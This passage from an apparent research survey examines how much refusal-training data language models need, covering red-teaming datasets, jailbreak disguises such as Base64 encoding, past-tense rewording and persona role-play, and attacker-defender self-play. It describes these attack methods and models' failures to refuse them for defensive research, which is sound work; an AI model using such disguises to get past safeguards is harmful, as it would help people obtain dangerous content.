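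The comparison also changes both the composition of the data and the loss. The 14,000-example run used a modified DPO loss that trains only on the parts of a response that most clearly make it good or bad. Detailed results for Qwen2-7B help to separate the two effects. Under ordinary DPO, the composed set of 14,000 examples scored 0.753 on Bal-Safe, compared with 0.699 for the set of 20,000 and 0.766 for the set of 60,000. The modified loss then raised the composed set's score to about 0.90. Better composition therefore made 14,000 examples nearly as good as 60,000, but most of the reported advantage came from the new loss.

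The Bal-Safe test consists of 10,000 difficult prompts from the company's search app, and the team has not released it. The prompts include disputed political events and negative information about leaders, so a model can raise its score partly by avoiding politically sensitive subjects. A developer with a different idea of harm might get different results from the same data. Tan and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't test against sophisticated attacks, so their result with 14,000 examples doesn't show how much data a model needs to resist disguised requests.

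Their last experiment supports the claim about knowledge. Even with the modified loss, Qwen2-7B responded safely to only 73% of explicit prompts. When the team let the model look up outside information and check its own answer, the figure rose to 90%, which none of the training methods had achieved for this kind of harm.

### The share of safety data and the size of the model

Similar numbers of safety examples can make up very different shares of the training data. Meta's 25,000 samples were 2.7% of its mixture, while 20,000 WildJailbreak examples were 11.8% of theirs. The share may matter because general examples mostly train a model to comply with requests. In the WildJailbreak experiments, the general examples trained almost nothing but compliance, because the team had filtered out the refusals.

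A model processes training examples in small batches, here 32 at a time. With 2,000 safety examples among 150,000 general ones, the average batch contains 0.4 safety examples. Many batches therefore contain none and train the model only to answer. With 60,000 safety examples, the average batch contains about nine.

Tan and colleagues recommend one explicit safety example for every 20 to 30 general examples, one implicit example for every 50 to 100, and one mixed example for every 100 to 200. Their own set has slightly fewer mixed examples, at one for every 260. For their 260,000 general examples, these ratios give between about 12,600 and 20,800 safety examples. For a mixture with 900,000 general examples, like Meta's, they give between 43,500 and 72,000. If the ratios hold at that scale, the popular range may partly reflect the size of the general datasets that developers happened to use.

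The number of safety examples seems to have mattered more than their share of the training mixture, at least between about 6% and 12%. Both series in *WildTeaming at Scale* include a model trained on 20,000 safety examples, one alongside 150,000 general examples and the other alongside 300,000. Halving the share barely changed the average score on disguised prompts, from 95.9% to 95.7%. The model with the lower share answered four more of the 159 direct requests.

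The share of safety data doesn't predict the loss of general ability either. Llama 3 8B lost more than seven points when safety data made up 18.8% of the mixture, while the WildJailbreak model lost only half a point on a standard knowledge test at 28.6%. The training methods and starting models differed, so the cause is uncertain. One plausible reason for the smaller loss is that half of the WildJailbreak examples were harmless prompts with helpful answers.

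While developing Llama 3, Meta found that its 8-billion-parameter model needed a higher proportion of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter model to reach comparable safety. The larger model was better at telling an adversarial request from a borderline but harmless one, so it could be equally safe with fewer false refusals. Meta used different safety mixtures for different model sizes.

A smaller difference in model size had less effect in *WildTeaming at Scale*. After training on 200,000 WildJailbreak examples, the 7-billion-parameter model failed on 14.0% of the public templates and the 13-billion-parameter model on 10.7%. A count that works for one model may not work for another.

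### Which parts of the range have support

If the aim is to refuse direct requests, the experiments give little reason to start at 20,000 examples, since WildJailbreak achieved most of its effect with 2,000. The case for 40,000 to 60,000 is stronger. Success rates for the public templates kept falling until 40,000, and Tan and colleagues say an ordinary mixture needs 60,000 or more, though their composed set came close to that result with less than a quarter of the data.

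The top of the range comes mainly from Llama 2, where safety scores improved as the data grew to 100,000 samples, but the model refused more borderline prompts. WildJailbreak showed some improvement beyond 100,000, so neither experiment shows that this number is a natural limit.

The word "pairs" is the least supported part of the rule. WildJailbreak consists of supervised examples, Llama 2's samples were probably supervised examples too, and DeepSeek trained its safety reward model on individually labelled responses. Only Tan and colleagues varied the number of preference pairs across the range, and their best overall result came from 14,000 pairs.

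## Why adversarial requests raise the number of examples needed

A few thousand examples can teach a model to refuse most direct requests, but some disguised ones still get through after 20,000. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) attributes part of the problem to mismatched generalisation. Pretraining data is far larger and more varied than refusal training data, so a model learns many abilities that its refusal training doesn't cover. When a harmful request is written in an unusual form, the model may still be able to follow it but fail to refuse.

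A clear example is Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. Large models seem to learn to read it during pretraining, but safety data probably contains few or no Base64 requests. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 answered encoded requests of a kind they refused in plain English. Synonyms for sensitive words, translation into other languages and unusual output formats can exploit the same gap between what models learn in pretraining and what safety data covers.

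Wei and colleagues also describe a second weakness, competing objectives, in which a prompt makes a model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse. Attacks based on the two weaknesses worked on all 32 prompts from the developers' safety tests and on more than 96% of prompts overall. Any on-topic answer counted as a success, even if it was inaccurate. Wider coverage in the training data addresses only the first weakness, the mismatch, because competing objectives come from what the training rewards.

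The mismatch could grow as models improve. A more capable model can understand requests disguised in more ways, and Wei and colleagues argue that its safety training has to expand to match. However, Meta's larger Llama 3 model needed a lower proportion of safety data than the smaller one, so better recognition of disguised requests may offset some of the added need for training.

### A change of tense

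Simply rewording a request in the past tense can expose the gap. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), Andriushchenko and Flammarion had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did such things in the past. They tried 20 versions of each request and counted the attack as a success if any version drew a harmful answer.

With GPT-4 as the judge, the attack success rate on GPT-4o rose from 1% for direct requests to 88% for reworded ones. With a stricter judge model, it was 65%. A single rewording was enough 57% of the time. The overall attack success rate was 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 27% for the chat version of Llama 3 8B. All of these models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

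Questions about the future worked less well than questions about the past, with success rates of 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that safety data may contain more harmful requests about the future, or that models may treat questions about history as more innocent. Their experiments don't show which explanation is right. The past tense was less effective for harassment, disinformation and sexual content, perhaps because those requests contain alarming words in any tense.

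The team then tried to fix the problem in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which already refused direct requests. They took 50 of the 100 requests, wrote 394 past-tense versions, and paired each version with the same one-line refusal. They kept these examples fixed, varied the number of ordinary conversations added to them, and tested the model on the other 50 requests. The numbers of conversations below are calculated from the reported proportions.

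| Refusals as a share of the mixture | Ordinary conversations | Past-tense attack success | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | about 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | about 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | about 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | about 900 | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples closed the gap, even for requests that were not in the training data. But with the same 394 refusals, the over-refusal rate ranged from 6% to 61%, depending on how much ordinary conversation was mixed in. The harmless test prompts matched the harmful ones in topic but not in tense, so these rates don't measure how often the model would refuse a harmless question about history.

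Fixing every disguise this way would take more than 2.2 million examples, at 394 for each of the 5,688 types that *WildTeaming at Scale* found in real chat logs. The published datasets are much smaller, so they can only work if training on some disguises also protects against others.

### Attacks that were not in the training data

Training on direct requests gives some protection against disguised ones, but often not much. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B on two datasets, one with 800 harmful and 2,500 helpful prompts and the other with 5,000 harmful and 30,000 helpful prompts. The harmful prompts were all direct requests paired with refusals.

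Even the smaller set taught the model to refuse direct requests well. The models did poorly against four kinds of attack missing from both sets: public jailbreak templates, a cipher, requests reworded in the past tense, and persuasive framing. The larger set helped, especially against the last two, although it added no disguised requests. The amount of helpful data grew at the same time, so it is not certain what caused the improvement.

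The team explains the weakness with a standard result about learning from one kind of data and testing on another, which they state informally:

$$\epsilon_{\text{test}} \le \epsilon_{\text{train}} + d(p_{\text{train}}, p_{\text{test}}) + \lambda$$

Here ε is the attack success rate on the training or test distribution, d is the distance between those distributions inside the model's representations, and λ is an error that training can't remove. Adding direct requests to the training data reduces ε, which soon becomes small. Adding disguised examples can also reduce d. When the team plotted the models' activations, direct harmful requests were clearly separate from helpful prompts, but the unseen attacks were mixed in with the helpful prompts.

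Wang, Qin and colleagues argue that the model has already learned enough to refuse these attacks. When they took the best of 128 sampled responses instead of the single most likely one, attack success fell by 60% on average. This test is lenient because a real user sees only one response, while a model that refuses just 2% of the time has about a 92% chance of refusing at least once in 128 tries.

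*AlphaSteer*, a defence that adjusts a model's activations as it runs, gave Mistral 7B little protection against unfamiliar attacks in *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026). One of the test attacks used another language model to keep rewriting a request. After training on one other family of attacks, the model scored 38.5% for harmful output on this attack, and training on two more families lowered the score only to 35.7%. When the training data included the rewriting attack itself, the score fell to 7.8%.

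*AttentionSwitch* (2026) is strong counter-evidence. This method learns to strengthen or weaken selected attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. A version trained only on direct harmful requests rejected 96.4% of attacks, compared with 96.6% for a version also trained on two families of jailbreaks. Neither method is refusal tuning, but together they suggest that the need for disguised examples depends heavily on what the training changes.

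The number of examples needed also depends on the form of the response. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025), models learned to work out an answer and then check it for safety. Just 500 examples made the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 chat model much more robust. Adding more kinds of jailbreak further improved resistance to two attack methods missing from the training data, but it also made the training set larger.

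### An illustration of coverage

By a rough calculation, the number of disguises could push a dataset into the tens of thousands of examples. WildJailbreak has 13 risk categories and 5,688 types of disguise, which makes 73,944 combinations of a risk and a disguise. Each disguised prompt uses two to seven types, or 4.5 on average if each number is equally common, so covering every combination once would take at least 16,400 or so prompts.

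Suppose that every combination is also equally likely. N prompts then make 4.5N draws, and each draw misses a particular combination with probability 1 − 1/73,944. The expected share of combinations that never appear is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{73{,}944}\right)^{4.5N} \approx \exp\left(-\frac{4.5N}{73{,}944}\right)$$

| Disguised harmful prompts (N) | Average appearances per combination | Combinations that never appear |
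|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.12 | 89% |
| 20,000 | 1.2 | 30% |
| 60,000 | 3.7 | 2.6% |
| 100,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |

The results closely match the popular range of 20,000 to 100,000, but they don't establish it, partly because real disguises are very unevenly distributed. A dataset that follows real use will cover the common ones early and miss rare ones for a long time. A combination 100 times rarer than average has a 94% chance of being absent from 100,000 prompts.

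More importantly, models don't need to see every combination. The smallest training set in the WildJailbreak scaling experiment had only about 500 disguised harmful prompts, which could have covered about 3% of the combinations. Yet only 9.5% of the attacks with new disguises succeeded against the model trained on that set.

The number of examples needed also depends on what counts as a separate disguise. In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) argue that new jailbreaks mostly recombine skills from older ones. According to the paper's project page, the team extracted 16,901 skills from 32 papers on attacks and reduced them to about 397 basic ones. By combining five to seven basic skills from earlier attacks, they could reconstruct a typical skill used in attacks published after 15 August 2024.

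The same arithmetic can support almost any dataset size, depending on how the disguises are counted and combined. If there were only 397 types of disguise, 2,000 prompts would leave about 17% of the combinations unseen, instead of 89%. If a model had to see every pair of the original 5,688 disguises in every risk category, even 100,000 prompts would leave 99.6% unseen.

Dabas and colleagues also found that training models on varied combinations of the basic skills made them more resistant to unseen attacks, including attacks spread over several turns of conversation, while over-refusal stayed low. They conclude that the range of skills covered matters as well as the amount of data. This is better evidence for the value of variety than the calculation above, though it doesn't give a minimum number of examples either.

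### A theorem about robust classification

Theory gives a reason to expect that a model needs more data to resist an adversary than to be accurate on ordinary inputs. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for a simple classification problem in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Each example is a list of d numbers drawn from one of two groups, which are centred on opposite points θ and −θ. Each number contains a signal of about 1 plus random noise of up to about d^(1/4).

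An ordinary classifier only has to name the right group. A robust one has to do so even after an adversary shifts every number by up to ε. The robust error is the probability that some allowed shift produces a wrong answer:

$$\Pr\big[\exists\, x' : \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ f(x') \ne y\big]$$

Here x is the original example, x′ the shifted one, y the correct group and f the classifier. One training example is enough to bring the ordinary error down to 1% with high probability. For shifts of a fixed small size, the number n needed for low robust error satisfies

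$$\frac{c}{\log d} \le \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}} \le c'$$

where c and c′ are constants. The requirement therefore grows roughly with the square root of d. With too few examples, no learning algorithm can do much better than chance against the adversary, however much computing power it has.

An ordinary classifier combines many numbers, each a weak clue, and the random errors in them largely cancel out. An adversary can push every number in the most damaging direction, so the errors accumulate and the classifier needs a much better estimate of θ. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in each number of that estimate to about d^(1/4)/√n, which is no larger than the signal once n reaches about √d.

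Schmidt and colleagues found a similar pattern in a set of more than 600,000 pictures of house numbers, where ordinary accuracy levelled off well before accuracy under attack did.

The theorem is only a loose analogy for refusals. It deals with small numerical shifts, while disguising a request can mean rewriting the whole prompt. It also describes a classifier that starts with no knowledge of the two groups, whereas a pretrained model already recognises many kinds of harm. And its formula, which is based on the number of dimensions, can't be used to calculate how many preference pairs are needed.

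The extra data isn't always necessary, even in theory. Schmidt and colleagues also studied examples made only of +1s and −1s. Rounding each shifted number back to the nearer value removes any shift smaller than 1, so a single example is enough for robust classification too. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of later work, likewise reports that the gap depends on how the data are distributed. Similarly, a language model that could reliably turn any disguised request back into a direct one would need far fewer disguised examples.

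### The responses that preference data leaves out

A preference dataset can include every way of disguising a harmful request and still lack some of the responses a model might give. This matters most for offline training, such as ordinary DPO, which uses a fixed set of responses collected in advance. Online training, such as reinforcement learning, keeps sampling new responses from the model.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, proved that DPO needs a stronger form of coverage than online training does. Their condition, called global coverage, applies to every possible model π:

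$$\max_{x,y}\ \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C$$

The prompts x come from the same distribution in training and use, and the reference model π_ref generates the responses for the dataset. Global coverage means that no response the trained model might favour is too rare under the reference model. If this condition holds, DPO's shortfall from the best possible model is at most proportional to C√ε, where ε measures the error in the rewards DPO implicitly learns from the data. Without global coverage, DPO has no such guarantee.

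Their counterexample has three possible responses, and the reference model only writes the first two. DPO can learn the rewards for those two almost perfectly and still give them a combined probability below 1. The remainder goes to the third response, much as probability moved outside the pair in outcome B of the worked DPO example.

A real language model gives every text a nonzero probability, so C is finite, but it can be too large to be useful. In the earlier DPO example, the refusal initially had a log-probability of −40. A model that always gave this refusal would require C to be at least e^40, or about 2 × 10^17.

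In online training, the dataset only has to cover models fairly close to the reference, because the penalty for drift applies to responses the model is writing now, including any the dataset missed. Song and colleagues added this kind of penalty to DPO and tested it on summarisation, but not on refusals, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The model drifted less from the reference, and its win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5%.

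DPO can sometimes make up for gaps in the preference data, because its updates change parameters that affect many responses at once. Song and colleagues give a small example in which it raises the probability of the best response, which the data never includes. Changing these shared parameters can also do harm. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows that an update on one pair can raise the probability of unwanted responses outside it, since DPO doesn't directly penalise them.

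Adding more disguised prompts may therefore do little to prevent harmful answers that are missing from the preference pairs. Preventing those requires more varied rejected responses in the dataset, or new ones sampled from the model during training.

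## How adversarial coverage is built

One source of disguised requests for training a model is red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can find and fix the weaknesses. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers in the United States.

Each worker tried to get harmful responses out of an AI assistant in a short conversation. At every turn the worker saw two responses and picked the more harmful one. This doubled the chances of finding a failure, and each choice also produced a preference pair, with the worker's pick as the rejected response. Anthropic trained its harmlessness reward model on the comparisons from a single 52-billion-parameter model, which is why 17,739 of the attacks were aimed at that model.

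The collection is less varied than its size suggests, because about 50 workers wrote roughly 80% of it. Anthropic paid most workers a fixed amount for every five conversations, which rewarded speed. Some reused a template that asked for an insulting term starting with a particular letter, so they could produce a new attack by changing a word or two.

The workers also missed whole types of attack. None asked for harmful code, although the models' training data included Python. Anthropic staff found that asking a model to play a malevolent character often worked, but the released data has no attacks of this type. When workers asked about explosives or drug synthesis, the team didn't know whether they had the expertise to judge the answers. Even across ordinary topics, reviewers agreed only moderately on whether an attack had succeeded, scoring 0.55 for yes-or-no judgements on a scale where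 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

More specific instructions might have filled some of these gaps. Ganguli and colleagues kept the instructions open-ended to encourage creativity, and they were unsure how to balance specificity with creativity.

### Disguises from real chat logs

The team behind WildJailbreak looked for attacks that nobody had commissioned. They searched two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, for the tactics that ordinary users had tried. *WildTeaming at Scale* describes a process that separates each disguise from the request inside it, so that any disguise can be applied to any request:

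1. **Filtering.** The team took single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged and gave the prompts to a model with only light safety training. They kept the roughly 16,850 prompts that drew a harmful answer.
2. **Extracting.** They read about 200 of these prompts and defined 35 tactics. GPT-4 then went through the full set, identified the plain request in each prompt, and listed the known and new tactics around it. This produced 105,438 tactics, or about six per prompt.
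3. **Clustering.** Many of the tactics were the same idea under different names. The team grouped them by the similarity of their definitions, which left 5,688 clusters. A stricter or looser threshold for similarity would have given a different number.
4. **Combining.** Two language models, Mixtral and GPT-4, rewrote each direct harmful request using between two and seven randomly chosen tactics.
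5. **Discarding.** One classifier removed rewrites that had drifted off topic, and another removed those that no longer asked for anything risky.

The last step matters for over-refusal as well as attack quality. A rewrite that had lost its harmful content would still be paired with a refusal, which would teach the model to refuse a harmless request.

A training set needs many different disguises, and some attack methods keep finding the same one. To measure this, the team calculated

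$$\mathrm{ASR}_{30}^{\times 5}=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\mathrm{ASR}_{30}^{@i}$$

where ASR₃₀^@i is the share of harmful requests for which a method finds i clearly different successful attacks within 30 tries. A method that always finds one attack but never a second scores 20%. AutoDAN, an automated search that starts from human-written jailbreaks, scored 19.4% against the open model Vicuna-7B. PAIR, which uses a language model to keep editing a request, scored 59.5%, and WildTeaming scored 88.1%. By the usual measure, which counts only one success per request, all three had rates between 89% and 95%.

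The same extraction method found few disguises in earlier public safety datasets. In samples of 500 prompts, it found 66 clusters of tactics in HH-RLHF, 66 in Bianchi and colleagues' data and 84 in Safe-RLHF. The chat logs contained 5,688 clusters, but that sample was more than 30 times as large, so a fairer comparison is with 666 public jailbreak templates, which contained 510. The older datasets also averaged about two tactics per prompt, compared with six in the chat logs.

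### What each part of the mixture contributes

To see which kinds of prompt mattered, the team fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on general examples plus different parts of WildJailbreak. The first three columns of results give attack success rates, and the last gives the refusal rate on harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks.

| Safety data added | Direct requests | Disguised requests | Public templates | Harmless prompts refused |
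|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Older public datasets | 66.0% | 67.7% | 27.3% | 0.4% |
| Direct prompts only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Adversarial prompts only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Harmful prompts only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |

A model trained only on direct prompts still answered more than half of the adversarial ones, which disguise the harmful request. Training only on adversarial prompts made the model refuse nearly all of those, but it still answered about a fifth of the direct ones. It may have learned partly to recognise the disguise instead of the harm.

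The model trained only on harmful prompts fits that explanation, since it refused 54.4% of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. Yet it refused only 10.0% of the safe prompts in XSTest, close to the 8.8% refused by the model trained on the full mixture. A developer who measured over-refusal with XSTest alone would have missed the problem, because XSTest's safe prompts are direct questions.

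Harmless examples also seem to make a model harder to attack. When the model was trained on harmful prompts only, 36.7% of the public templates succeeded, compared with 14.0% for the full mixture. One plausible reason is that when harmless prompts come in the same disguises as harmful ones, the model can't rely on a prompt's style to choose the right response and has to attend to the request itself. Leaving out the harmless examples probably also made the training set smaller, which could explain some of the difference.

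The older public datasets were HH-RLHF, Safe-RLHF and a collection of Do Anything Now prompts. Training on this mixture clearly improved results only on the public templates, which are the same kind of prompt as the Do Anything Now collection. The lack of other disguises helps explain the poor result on disguised requests, but not the worse result on direct ones.

A more likely cause there is that the preferred response can also be harmful, since Anthropic's workers only had to pick the worse of two responses. A reward model can still learn from the difference between them, but supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate the preferred response even when it is harmful.

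### Prompts from personas and lists of harms

Chat logs cover only the subjects that users happened to raise, so some harms may have very few examples. *TRIDENT* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) started instead from a list of 14 kinds of harm, including violent crime, defamation and the misuse of programming tools.

For each kind, a version of Llama 3.1 8B without the usual safeguards wrote realistic scenarios, then invented people who might appear in them, giving each an occupation, a personality and a life history. To reach harms outside the original list, the model then added people whom these personas might know. Finally, it played each person and wrote the harmful requests they might make. For example, it wrote formal requests when playing a politician and technical ones when playing a cybercriminal.

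The team used a safety classifier to remove harmless prompts and a measure of word overlap to remove near-duplicates. GPT-4o mini wrote the responses, which explain the problem with each request and offer legitimate help. The resulting set, TRIDENT-Core, has 26,311 examples. For a second set of 18,773 examples, TRIDENT-Edge, the team disguised prompts with six published jailbreak methods and used a disguised version when it got past Llama 3.1 8B.

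TRIDENT-Core covers harms more evenly than the six older datasets that the team examined. GPT-4o mini sorted the prompts from all seven into 100 categories of malicious intent, and the team calculated the entropy of each distribution:

$$H=-\sum_{k=1}^{100}p_k\log_2 p_k$$

Here p_k is the share of prompts in category k, and a higher value means a more even spread. TRIDENT-Core scored 6.21, which is what 74 equally common categories would give. The older datasets scored between 5.08 and 5.56, equivalent to 34 to 47 such categories.

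To test whether a variety of disguises helps, the team trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same underlying requests in different forms. Training on past-tense requests alone gave no protection against persona-based disguises, which succeeded 49% of the time afterwards, compared with 44% before. Training on a mixture of all six methods reduced the rate to 9%, but that mixture included persona-based disguises. A separate set of Do Anything Now jailbreaks is a better test. Their success rate was 49% before training, 30% after the past-tense set and 20% after the mixture. These rates count only responses that scored 5 out of 5 for harmfulness.

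When the team compared its dataset with others, it limited each one to 3,000 harmful prompts. This controls for size but leaves out WildJailbreak's harmless prompts. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama 3.1 model on the full datasets. Training on TRIDENT-Edge gave better protection against jailbreaks, but the model refused 59.2% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 6.4% after training on WildJailbreak.

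### Why a fixed dataset ages

Even a varied dataset contains only the kinds of attack that its creators knew about or could generate. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset will probably not cover new jailbreak methods. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly this can become a problem, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated between February and December 2023.

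A detector is a separate classifier that labels prompts before they reach the language model. When one was trained on the first month of data, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Retraining it every week on its own labels cut the share of attacks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, with one false alarm per thousand harmless prompts. This needed no new human labels because most jailbreaks changed gradually, so the detector could usually label the next version correctly, and that label could be used for retraining. The approach fails when an attack is completely new.

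A model with refusal tuning may go out of date at a different rate from a detector. The data also covers only general-purpose jailbreaks written by people, and the team assumed that attackers weren't adapting to the detector, which could go out of date sooner if they did. Piet and colleagues note that retraining a large language model is slow and expensive, so its safety training is often months or more behind the latest attacks.

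Adversarial data becomes less useful as new attacks appear and as each round of training changes the model's weaknesses. Prompts that exposed the previous version's weaknesses may no longer be informative.

### Repeated rounds of attack and retraining

One response is to generate new attacks after every update. In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) did this at Meta with two copies of the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, one as the attacker and the other as the target. They began with about 2,400 handwritten adversarial prompts and set aside roughly 700 for testing. The attacker first learned to turn one harmful prompt into another with a similar topic and style.

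In each round, the attacker wrote new prompts and the target answered them. One reward model scored the answers for safety and another for helpfulness. Prompts that drew unsafe answers became training data for the attacker. The target trained on its own answers that scored well on both, so no one had to write refusals.

This selection means that the target trains mainly on prompts it already handles well. The team partly made up for this in the first and last rounds. In the first, they added answers that the target wrote with a safety instruction in its prompt, then trained it to give similar answers without the instruction. In the last, they sampled several answers to each prompt, which gave the target more chances to produce a good one.

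The table shows the share of unsafe responses, as scored by the safety reward model.

| Test prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic's | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| New prompts from the attacker | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

The attacker improved as fast as the target in the second round but more slowly after that. The team stopped after the fourth round because too few attacks succeeded to provide enough training data for a fifth. They suggest further progress would need outside help, such as human red-teamers or other jailbreak methods.

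The same safety reward model selected the training data and scored the results, so the scores may overstate the improvement. Human reviewers found a smaller improvement on the team's own test, where unsafe responses fell from 17.2% to 8.0%. They rated 4.2% of responses unsafe for Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter chat model, which had far more human-written safety data.

Ge and colleagues also varied the amount of safety data and found the results did not improve steadily as it grew. They controlled the amount by changing the minimum scores an answer needed to be included. Lower thresholds let in more examples but also worse ones, so the experiment shows a trade-off between quantity and quality, but not whether more data of the same quality would have helped.

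### Attackers and defenders that train together

In self-play training, the attacks keep changing as the model learns. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model as both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a direct prompt to disguise it, and the defender responds to the rewritten prompt without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A judge model then labels the result, and reinforcement learning updates the shared model for both roles.

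In the simplest version, the attacker π_A tries to minimise the same quantity J that the defender π_D tries to maximise:

$$\min_{\pi_A}\ \max_{\pi_D}\ J(\pi_A,\pi_D)$$

J is the expected reward when the attacker writes the prompt and the defender responds. The reward is negative for a harmful response and 0 for a plain refusal. Liu and colleagues prove that the defender is safe against every prompt if the two reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. If some prompt still drew harmful responses on average, the attacker could use it every time and make the expected reward negative. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, so the two would not be at an equilibrium.

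This guarantee is limited because it depends on what the judge classifies as harmful, and real training may never reach an equilibrium. It also applies only to the average response to each prompt. In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger version in which every response the defender might give is safe, but they acknowledge that finding the exact equilibrium is generally infeasible for large models.

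A defender could win the simple game by refusing everything, so half of the starting prompts in Liu and colleagues' experiment were harmless. The defender lost points for refusing a harmless prompt, and the attacker gained them. The attacker also had to keep each prompt's original intent, harmful or harmless.

The next table compares self-play with reinforcement learning on a fixed set of attacks, for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 chat model. Both methods also used ordinary conversations as training data. The last row shows the share of harmless prompts the model refused, and the other rows show attack success rates.

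| Test prompts | Before | Fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised requests, WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Disguised requests, HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Public templates | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Direct requests, HarmBench | 5.6% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Harmless prompts in disguise | 0.8% | 1.2% | 3.1% |

Self-play had a clear advantage on disguised requests but almost none on direct requests or public templates. The defender trained on fixed attacks soon became nearly perfect against them, but that improvement didn't fully carry over to other tests. Self-play also helped against attacks that adapt to the model. PAIR's success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8%, although a method that plans attacks over several turns still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%.

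Training the attacker against a changing defender also made its attacks more varied. Against a fixed defender, the attacker used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks, and the effective number of tactics rose from 1.9 to 4.6. That is still a narrow range compared with the 35 hand-defined WildTeaming tactics used to classify the attacks.

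Wen and colleagues argue that one model shouldn't play both roles, because the two goals pull its parameters in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues found it critical to scale the training signal separately for each role, which suggests that the conflict exists but can be managed. *MAGIC* uses separate models and updates one while the other stays fixed. Its attacker first needed supervised training on disguised prompts because an ordinary chat model often refused to write them. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) keeps a single model for both roles and replaces yes-or-no labels with a harm score from 1 to 5. *TriPlay-RL* (2026), which uses three roles, describes balancing safety and usefulness as a continuing difficulty for this kind of training.

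Self-play still needs a large set of prompts. Liu and colleagues started from 26,000 direct prompts and Wen and colleagues from 30,000, all from WildJailbreak and half of them harmless. The attacker can disguise these prompts in new ways but has to preserve their intent, so the range of harms still depends largely on the original dataset.

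## Why harmful prompts and responses are hard to generate

Language models wrote much of the data described so far, since human writers are slow and expensive. But the models that write best have usually had safety training, so they may refuse to produce the text that refusal tuning needs. Their output also tends to be repetitive and unlike what real attackers send.

### Generators that refuse

Harmful prompts are easier to get than harmful responses, because a request for dangerous instructions is much less dangerous than the instructions. *Do-Not-Answer* (2023) had to steer GPT-4 to get it to write risky questions, and even then GPT-4 could return templates instead of finished questions. More recent models seem to need less steering. *The Safety Operator* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 200 matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, including requests about malware, fraud and weapons.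 In *PolicyAlign*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave a frontier model a written safety policy and had it write prompts that violate the policy. They warn that the quality can be uneven, especially in new or specialised fields where the generator has little knowledge.

Supervised refusal data doesn't need harmful responses, but a preference pair usually needs one as its rejected response. *From Threat to Tool* (Chae, Jin and Kim, 2025) reports that safety-trained models gave harmful responses an average of only 2.15% of the time across four benchmarks. At that rate, collecting 20,000 rejected responses would take about 930,000 attempts. The harmful responses would probably also cluster around the few subjects that the models handle worst.

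One way round this is to use a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic used one to make training data for classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs for weapons-related content. The helpful-only model wrote prompts from a list of permitted and restricted subjects, then wrote harmful and harmless outputs for them. It still refused occasionally, so the team used another model to filter out the refusals. A helpful-only model is probably the best source of fluent harmful text, but few people outside the large developers have access to one that writes as well as a leading chat model.

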